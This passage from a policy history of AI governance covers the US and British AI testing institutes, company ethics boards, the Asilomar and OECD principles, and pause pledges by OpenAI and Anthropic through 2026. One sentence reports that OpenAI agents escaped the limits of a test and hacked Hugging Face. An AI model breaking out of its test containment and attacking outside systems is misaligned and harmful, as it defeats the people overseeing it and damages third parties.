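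Voluntary access depends on other governments as well as on companies. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners saw the models. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the administration dropped the request in October. British access had been interrupted for 17 days.

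British MPs had already begun to doubt the voluntary approach because, in July, several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Chi Onwurah chairs the Commons science committee, the successor to the one that proposed a standing commission in 2016. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering legal requirements.

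### New names and different fortunes

Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. In February the British one became the AI Security Institute, and the government said the institute would focus on crime and national security, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a turn away from regulation. Both bodies still tested how useful models were for hacking and making biological weapons.

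In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). By October the American centre, CAISI, had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Despite the new name, its tests are not limited to machines cleverer than people.

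The US center has a budget of only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. That implies roughly $80 million a year for the British institute, which already had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported.

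CAISI also had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems.

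Its independence is also in question. The administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarised a report in The Information. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

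Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be right, but interference would matter more, because the centre's main product is technical judgement. Calo had wanted such a body to be "neutral". The end of the centre's public reports makes the new reporting line more worrying, because published results would at least let outsiders check whether political pressure had changed them.

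The centre still publishes some material. On 24 November it asked for public comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which explains how to test models but does not give the centre's own test results. The White House completed a framework for testing frontier models in August, following an executive order in June, but had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

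Britain's AI Security Institute has been more open and has more influence at the top of government. It publishes comparisons of models on its website, one of which found that recent models with freely downloadable weights were as good at hacking as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked the institute to publish a letter in which it had briefed him on the growing risks. He also offered its expertise to other countries and to AI companies, according to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). This is close to the role Calo had in mind for his commission, although in another country.

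### How much of Calo's list survives

The table sets Calo's six tasks beside the work of CAISI, including the period since it became CAISSI.

| Calo's task | CAISI's work |
|---|---|
| Direct federal money to basic research | Hardly any; its whole budget is $10 million a year |
| Attract skilled technologists | Yes, but staff have left and it has no permanent head |
| Advise other federal agencies | Yes, mainly on security risks from advanced models |
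| Advise federal, state and local lawmakers | Not one of its main tasks |
| Bring together companies, academics and others | Partly, through agreements with developers and public comments on its guidance |
| File briefs in court cases | Not part of its stated work |

CAISI therefore only partly matches Calo's proposal. It comes closest in advising agencies, but even there its scope is much narrower than he intended. He wanted one body that could advise regulators in fields as different as cars and finance, while CAISI's testers look for a few severe dangers in a few very capable models.

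CAISI's work is more like NASA's Toyota investigation than like what was on the list. In both cases, government experts examined a private company's complicated product because the usual officials couldn't. But CAISI examines models before their release and has no power of its own to block one, whereas NASA examined cars already on the road for a regulator that could order a recall. Members of Congress have proposed a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block releases, but none of their bills had become law by early December 2026.

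So far, Reason's prediction about growing budgets and powers has not come true for CAISI. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously to establish the centre in law, with $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The pressure to expand it has come from lawmakers and from OpenAI, which asked for more funding and support for the centre.

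Loesel shares the magazine's general fear. He points to China, where officials began with a register of algorithms and safety reviews, and later started to withhold approval until a model satisfied them, including on ideology. But unlike the magazine, he recommends using CAISI, because voluntary tests would let the government learn about dangerous models without giving it a veto. It is unclear whether a government would still accept having no veto after a test found something alarming.

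Calo's warning about NIST has held up better, though not completely. CAISI has depended on an acting head who also runs NIST, and the White House has complained about working through the Commerce Department. An independent commission with its own budget and a head appointed for a fixed term might have avoided some of this. But the British institute is also part of a government department, and it has had far more money and steadier political support. The American centre's troubles seem to come at least as much from how little the administration and Congress have invested in it as from its place in the government. Using NIST also had an advantage, since it already had measurement scientists and long experience of working with industry on voluntary standards.

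Calo's proposal counts as transformed under the four-way classification. The United States has a public body of technical experts on AI, and its role is still mainly advisory. But it focuses on frontier models instead of robots, its main task is testing, and it is part of an existing agency.

There is little evidence that the AI safety institutes grew out of Calo's proposed robotics commission, and without a founding document that cites him, the two can only be said to resemble each other. Calo's university co-hosted one of the White House's public workshops on AI in 2016, so officials very probably knew his idea, but the report that followed favoured existing agencies. The institutes of 2023 had more immediate origins in the British taskforce, the Bletchley Park summit and the alarm that followed ChatGPT. They also more closely match the proposal in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor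 AI Development* (2021), in which Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, urged governments to build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do.

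## Company ethics boards and shared principles

In January 2014, eight months before Calo proposed a public commission of experts, Google promised a private ethics board as part of its purchase of DeepMind, a London company that hoped to build general-purpose AI. The reported price was £400 million. DeepMind had made the joint board a condition of the sale, and the board would set rules for what Google could do with the technology, according to TechYes' *Googles deepmind acquisition might be about search not robots*. Hurn (2017), in *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, recalled that nobody confirmed the board's existence when the companies announced the deal, and that the public learned of it from a leak.

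### DeepMind's ethics board

According to Stanford CIS's *More on DeepMind*, Patrick Lin, who directed an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, thought an ethics board should only raise issues that software designers might overlook. A board that sets rules, by contrast, can stop a product. Google never published its board's members or powers, so outsiders could not tell which kind it had set up.

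Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, attended one meeting at SpaceX in 2015, and both soon backed a new competitor, OpenAI. Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, quoted in a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong, gives the side of DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, who was angry because he believed they had listened to his plans and then used them to "double-cross him". Any company that wants expert overseers has this problem, because the people who understand its work best may also want to compete with it.

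DeepMind tried more open arrangements too. In 2016 it appointed a panel to review its work with Britain's National Health Service, and the panel published its findings. In October 2017, after a controversy over patients' data, DeepMind set up an ethics research unit of eight people with outside advisers and planned to triple the staff within a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017). The health panel lasted about three years, and Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* described its end in 2019.

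DeepMind's managers also spent years negotiating for more independence, suggesting a partial spin-out or a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021 (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*). An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. Google had a financial reason to refuse, because it was covering DeepMind's losses, which were £477 million in 2019 according to TechYes.

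Two changes in 2026 moved control further from DeepMind's founders. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). The same month, Google was preparing to move a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, which also handles lobbying. Some people inside the company worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models (DIGITIMES, 2026, *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul*).

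Google still reviews its own AI for risks, so part of the board's work continues in a different form, but the joint control that DeepMind bargained for in 2014 appears to have been abandoned.

Hassabis had turned to the idea of an outside body by July 2026, when he called for a US-led watchdog. He told Axios that Washington's sudden freeze on Anthropic's strongest models in June had been "a bit of a wake-up call" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). By September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on a self-regulatory body based on his proposal, according to Digital Journal (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American brokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Brokers who deal with the public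 must belong to it, and it can fine or expel them. AI companies could copy its structure by themselves, but they would need a law to make membership compulsory.

### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had already founded a joint organisation, the Partnership on AI, in September 2016. Each had one seat on its board of ten. Fortune (2016) reported that it would carry out research and recommend best practices on matters such as fairness, privacy and reliability, and that it did not intend to lobby governments. It had no power to inspect or punish its members.

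Campaigners and academics also joined the Partnership, and some were disappointed. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, said on joining that ethical principles could "only be a first step" and that binding safeguards must follow. It resigned in October 2020, complaining in its letter that civil society had a shrinking role and that it had not found that the Partnership "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". Baidu, the only Chinese member, left the same year, citing the membership fee and its own finances.

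The Partnership has kept growing all the same. Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) counts more than 150 organisations in over 20 countries. In July 2026 the Partnership announced a public tracker where organisations can report their steps to use AI responsibly, and an annual assessment of whether those steps produce results. The assessment could eventually provide evidence to answer Access Now's complaint. In October the Partnership began work on AI and psychological well-being.

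The Partnership on AI is also more involved in policy than its founders suggested it would be. By 2025 it was publishing posts on the EU AI Act's code of practice and responding to an official consultation on the EU's AI strategy. At its July forum, speakers argued that governments should look more closely at existing rules before creating new ones.

Companies and philanthropies pay for this work. According to Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025*, a research director at Apple chairs the board, and Helen King of Google DeepMind joined it that year. The report lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft as partners, but not Anthropic or any Chinese company that develops leading models.

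The Partnership counts as adopted because it still does roughly what its founders announced and still has no legal force. It was easier to achieve than most of the early proposals because it required companies to talk and pay a fee, but not to change any product.

### How the Asilomar Principles were chosen

The Partnership was founded first and then looked for good practices. The Future of Life Institute started with principles instead, inviting more than 100 people to the Asilomar conference centre in California in January 2017 to agree on them.

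The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the Asilomar principles were written. The organisers collected opinions on how to manage AI from published reports, looked for overlaps, and condensed them into a draft list. They surveyed the guests before the conference and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed each principle, added several, and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then asked everyone which versions they supported and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants accepted.

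The high threshold ensured broad agreement among the guests, but it also favoured wording that hardly anyone could oppose. One principle advised against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it because he disliked unjustified assumptions, but he was bothered by what he took to be its hidden message, that superhuman AI might arrive very soon. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville supported the same wording because he thought researchers should prepare for AI to become as capable as possible.

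Some of the principles, listed in full in Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *The Asilomar AI Principles*, were specific enough to test. One reads, "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why." The unexplained failures that Tutt described the same year would not have met this standard. Another would require any AI system involved in a court's decision to give an explanation "auditable by a competent human authority". A third would give people the right to "access, manage and control the data they generate".

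The principle on data was hardly new. In April 2016 the European Union had passed its General Data Protection Regulation, which included enforceable rights to see personal data and in some cases to have a company delete it. The regulation was also broader, because it covers both data that people generate and data that others collect about them. Blue and Hogan (2024) point out in *Getting democracy wrong* that the Asilomar wording covers only the data people generate.

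In August 2018 California's legislature endorsed all 23 Asilomar principles in a resolution that created no duties or penalties. When the state passed a law on frontier AI developers in 2025, lawmakers drew on a recent expert report for its opening findings, not on those principles.

### The OECD principles and a phrase that became law

Governments produced a more influential list in May 2019. Forty-two countries adopted the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies that compares and coordinates economic policy. The five principles covered shared benefits, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability, and came with five recommendations for national policy. A month later, leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's.

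The OECD principles are not binding. Much of their content resembles the Asilomar list, but they do not mention Asilomar. Governments revised the principles in May 2024, after the spread of general-purpose chatbots. They added misinformation to the concerns the principles cover, and called for ways to override, repair or safely shut down a system that threatens to cause undue harm.

They influenced law most clearly through the definition of AI in the same document. The table compares that definition with those in successive versions of the EU AI Act.

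| Text | What the system works towards | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, May 2019 | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" |
| European Commission's draft Act, April 2021 | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions" |
| OECD revision, November 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
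| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |

European officials borrowed the OECD's wording for defining AI in 2021, and negotiators replaced it after the OECD revised its own. According to the AI Act's preamble, the definition should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations working on AI". The shared wording and this stated aim show that the Act's definition derives from the OECD's.

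The word "infers" determines who has legal duties under the Act. Suppose one bank buys a program that rejects loan applications by following fixed rules its staff wrote, and another buys a program that learned from past loans which applicants to reject. The Act imposes duties on the maker of the second program but doesn't cover the first. Marc Rotenberg, a lawyer who helped draft several AI policy frameworks, argues in *AI Policies Redux*, published in Communications of the ACM, that definitions of AI are mistaken to leave out rule-based systems because these have been part of AI from the start.

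The Asilomar principle that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided" did not become law. No institution had the job of turning it into a rule, and the governments that could do so needed each other's consent. In September 2026, nearly ten years after the principles were published, the Future of Life Institute was co-sponsoring a forum in New York where ministers still had to call for treaty negotiations to begin.

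### Google's principles, council and weapons pledge

Thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which the company's software analysed drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and days later, in June 2018, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. They listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people.

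The pledge was more specific than most principles of the time, but it left Google room to work with armed forces, which Pichai said the company would continue to do in areas such as cybersecurity and training. It might not even have ruled out Maven, because software that labels objects in a video is not in itself meant to injure anyone.

In March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on AI ethics. The council would have had eight members and met four times that year, according to Piper's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019). ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* describes the council as an attempt to avoid another backlash like the one over Maven.

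Thousands of Google employees signed a letter objecting to the council's inclusion of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people, gay people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google ended the council little more than a week after announcing it and said it was "going back to the drawing board" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*).

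Ellen Pao, founder of the diversity organisation Project Include, told MIT Technology Review that Google had made a "huge mistake" by not telling council members who their colleagues would be. More careful appointments might have saved the council. But eight outsiders meeting once a quarter would still have relied on Google to tell them what it was building, and Google could have ignored their advice.

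In February 2025 Google removed its list of applications it would not pursue, which included weapons. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote in a blog post that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Google would now weigh benefits against risks and follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. DeepMind's founders had made it a term of the 2014 sale that Google not use their technology for military purposes.

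Google has abandoned its weapons pledge. Hassabis and Manyika had an argument for the change, since a democracy may need advanced weapons if its enemies have them. But the pledge lasted less than seven years, and Google needed nobody's permission to drop it. A year later, when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to lift its own limits on military use, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that safety and basic rights should not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy". He wanted lawmakers to enact the limits.

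### What studies of the guidelines found

By 2019 enough organisations had published principles for researchers to survey them. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 documents in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019). Companies and government agencies had each written a little over a fifth of them. More than a third came from the United States and Britain, and no African or South American country had produced one by itself.

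Jobin and her colleagues grouped the contents of the 84 documents under eleven broad values. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No value appeared in all 84. The documents differed on what the values meant, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. "Transparency" could mean publishing a program's code, explaining a single decision, or telling people that a company uses AI.

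Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues (2023) repeated the exercise with 200 documents. Transparency was again the most common theme, and very few of the documents were legally binding. So the vocabulary stayed fairly stable as the number of guidelines more than doubled.

In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether principles change what people do, using an older code, the Association for Computing Machinery's code for computing professionals. They presented 63 students and 105 software developers with eleven ethical decisions from everyday work, and showed the code to only some of them. Reading it made no statistically significant difference to their answers. This suggests that publishing a code has little effect by itself, though the experiment did not include the training and discipline that a company can use to enforce one.

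### A shield for industry or a vocabulary for law?

Many critics suspected that companies promoted principles to avoid laws. *Good governance as a response to discontents?* quotes the Oxford ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, who argued in 2019 that company codes give policymakers "a reason not to pursue new regulation".

American officials already had their own reasons to prefer soft law. Thierer, a policy researcher who favours light regulation, traces this preference to the Clinton administration, which decided in 1997 that governments should encourage the internet industry to regulate itself where possible. The Obama administration and the first Trump administration took much the same approach to AI. In the European Union, however, an expert group wrote ethics guidelines and a binding law followed. Company principles probably gave reluctant governments an excuse not to regulate, but it is hard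 to find a case where they changed a government's mind.

The complaint about a small circle has better support. Blue and Hogan object that the Asilomar meeting was open only to invited guests and let those who build AI set the terms of the debate. According to The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018), the guests included Musk, Hassabis, Bostrom, Etzioni and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. LeCun and Francesca Rossi of IBM, who also signed the Asilomar Principles, had helped to launch the Partnership on AI a few months earlier. A photograph published by Google DeepMind (2016) shows them together at the launch.

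The group of people involved in this work was still small in 2026. In October the Partnership on AI gave its annual awards to Verity Harding, who had led DeepMind's ethics unit in 2017, and to Manyika, who had helped explain why Google ended its weapons pledge.

Blue and Hogan compare the meeting with one also held at Asilomar, in 1975. The 140 participants, most of them molecular biologists, met to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering. They were a narrow group too, but the following year the US National Institutes of Health made compliance with their recommendations a condition of research funding. No public funder could impose a similar condition on companies that paid for their own AI research.

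Rotenberg defends principles as an early stage of lawmaking. He argues that each initiative builds on earlier ones, from the OECD principles to the EU AI Act, and that when generative AI arrived in 2022, policymakers already knew many elements of effective governance, such as impact assessments and supervisory authorities. He took part in the work he is defending, but the history of the OECD's definition supports him. There is much less evidence that the Asilomar principles led to law, since the law on personal data came before the principle and no treaty on weapons followed.

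The Future of Life Institute also used the Asilomar principles to criticize AI companies. In an open letter in March 2023, it quoted the principle that people should plan for and manage advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", accused AI laboratories of failing to do so, and asked them to stop training their most powerful models for six months.

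## Promises to pause or withhold research

The six-month halt that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023 had a precedent in biology. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to the DNA of another, producing "recombinant DNA". Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after other scientists asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped.

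In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on just two kinds of experiment. The first gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the second added DNA from animal viruses to bacteria. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. The moratorium lasted about seven months, until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants replaced it with safety rules. Riskier experiments needed a more tightly sealed laboratory and bacteria too weak to survive outside it, and a few experiments remained off limits.

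The biologists had advantages that AI companies lack. They could name the experiments that worried them, few laboratories could do those experiments, and public funders paid for most of the work. Nobody was yet selling products made with these techniques. Scientists who waited were also less likely to lose a discovery to a rival, because their rivals were waiting too.

### Asking for safety research

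Many AI researchers knew this history, but their first joint statements did not call for a halt. In January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Its signatories, who included Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and many leading AI researchers, wanted more research on making AI safe and useful, and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." An attached paper listed research problems, such as proving that a program meets its specification and keeping control of a system after switching it on. Musk gave $10 million, and that July the institute chose 37 projects to fund. The Asilomar Principles of 2017 called for developers to be cautious but did not call for them to stop.

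This was reasonable at the time, because Berg's group could point to particular experiments, while in 2015 nobody could say which AI research would turn out to be dangerous. The request for safety research counts as adopted, since the leading companies and several governments now fund such work, though many researchers think they fund too little of it.

### Two conditional ideas from 2018

In February 2018, when AI researchers usually published their methods and code for anyone to use, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Brundage, Avin, Clark and 23 colleagues, proposed withholding some research. It suggested, as an option to explore rather than a rule, that researchers in areas of special concern assess the risks before publication and then decide how much to release. Running finished code takes much less skill than copying a method from a general description, so a researcher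 could publish the idea and keep back the code, or share the code only with people who had a good reason to use it.

OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, published its Charter two months later. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", would become a race with no time for safety. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

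The promise is less precise than the number suggests. OpenAI would decide for itself how close a rival was and whether the rival shared its values, and a company in a hard race has an incentive to judge its competitors harshly. The Charter also gave OpenAI a reason to keep racing, because it stated that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have any influence.

The clause was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the company's newer documents give it little support. The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside, according to Desmarais (2026) in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. In them, OpenAI says only that it expects to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious problems before going further. In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said these principles guide its work.

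OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause, which counts as stalled at best. The directors who dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 reportedly asked Anthropic about a merger, but Anthropic declined and Altman returned within days. OpenAI also assumed in the clause that one project would pull ahead, but in 2026 several companies are only months apart.

### GPT-2 and the first trial of withholding

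OpenAI first tried holding back a model in February 2019, with the language model GPT-2. GPT-2 could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, which was new. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news or impersonate others online, so it released only a much smaller version. Its announcement quoted the Charter's prediction that safety concerns would reduce publishing, which is good evidence that the Charter's promise led to this decision.

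OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, and studied possible misuse with outside researchers in between. But in August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full-sized model, made with about $50,000 of computing. When OpenAI finished its release, it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

Critics concluded that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get publicity. The lack of misuse doesn't prove this, because GPT-2 may have been harmless, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. Outsiders caught up in six months, which shows how briefly one laboratory could delay the technology by itself.

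OpenAI kept its later large models on its own computers and sold access to them. This lets a company watch for misuse and cut off customers, but it also protects its business, so it is hard to know how much of the secrecy comes from caution. The 2018 proposal to weigh risks before publication counts as transformed, because companies now apply it mainly to model releases and much less to research papers.

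### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If they did not agree to it quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

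The threshold was hard to apply. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it, and a developer often can't tell how capable a model will be before training it. No laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, but it was still extending GPT-4. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July. No government imposed a moratorium, and the proposal for a six-month pause has been abandoned.

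In October 2025 the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could do this safely, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed within weeks. The proposed prohibition had no expiry date, unlike the 2023 pause, and would have let companies keep building weaker systems. Nobody has agreed on how to measure scientific consensus or public support, and no country has enacted the prohibition.

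### Company frameworks with a stopping condition

Some companies also set conditions for stopping their own work. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed dangerous capabilities, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and the safeguards each would require. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

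Under the first version of its promise, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example to stop a reckless developer from causing a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, widened this exception considerably by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. OpenAI gave itself a similar option in 2025.

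The frameworks changed what companies built. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The threshold led to a precaution, as intended, but no company is publicly known to have stopped training because a model had crossed one.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) keeps two conditions for delay, both for models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, for as long as it believes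 its lead is significant. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have contained the risk of catastrophe, until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

OpenAI promised in its Charter to give way if it was behind, and Anthropic now promises to wait if it is far ahead or if everyone else is careful. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, when a pause would be hardest and probably most needed.

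Williams and Freund, who work on AI policy, disliked the change at first but came to accept most of it. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a very expensive halt. But they note that many people had taken the promise as binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own frameworks without adopting the new risk reports that Anthropic offered in exchange. The stopping condition counts as transformed because Anthropic still has one but has made it depend on its competitors.

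### What companies held back in 2026

Anthropic still delayed a model nine months after dropping the promise. Pressure had been building from inside the industry. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that prevention needed time to keep up with AI's growing capabilities. That month Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). Soon afterwards Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's safety test results.

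On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced steps Anthropic was taking, chiefly delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and the company may extend it.

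Some news reports described the six weeks as a delay in releasing a model, but Anthropic announced several separate steps.

| Step | What it holds back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed pretraining | Training of the next model, while other research continues | At least six weeks |
| Paused general releases | Public access to new frontier models | Until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve |
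| Limited internal use | Employees' use of one frontier model | During further testing and work on monitoring |
| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model in research to make AI more capable | 14 days, as an experiment |

Amodei said Anthropic had already taken the steps on releases and internal use (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). So far, it had only promised the waiting period. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

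The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thought this estimate slightly too low. The effect is so small largely because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. The group expected the 14-day wait to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development.

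Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since a delay can reduce a company's lead without slowing AI much overall. These estimates come from a model of an uncertain future, so their exact size matters less than the comparison, in which holding back a training run seems to do less than keeping new models out of AI research.

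Outsiders also find it hard to confirm that a delay is real. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and needed its computers for later stages anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle on a fake pause. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including the testing organisation METR, access similar to that of employees. These evaluators might be able to settle such questions if the company let them publish their findings.

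### Does it help to stop alone?

Opponents of a unilateral pause argue that it would remove a careful developer and leave the less careful ones. Anthropic's policy says that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and that the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Amodei also argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Another reader of the LessWrong post put rough numbers on this, assuming an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic leads and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance by 20 percentage points, unless it persuaded others to slow down too. If a general slowdown would raise the chance to 95%, Anthropic would need to believe that its example was at least 57% likely to bring one about to justify stopping, and few people would be that confident.

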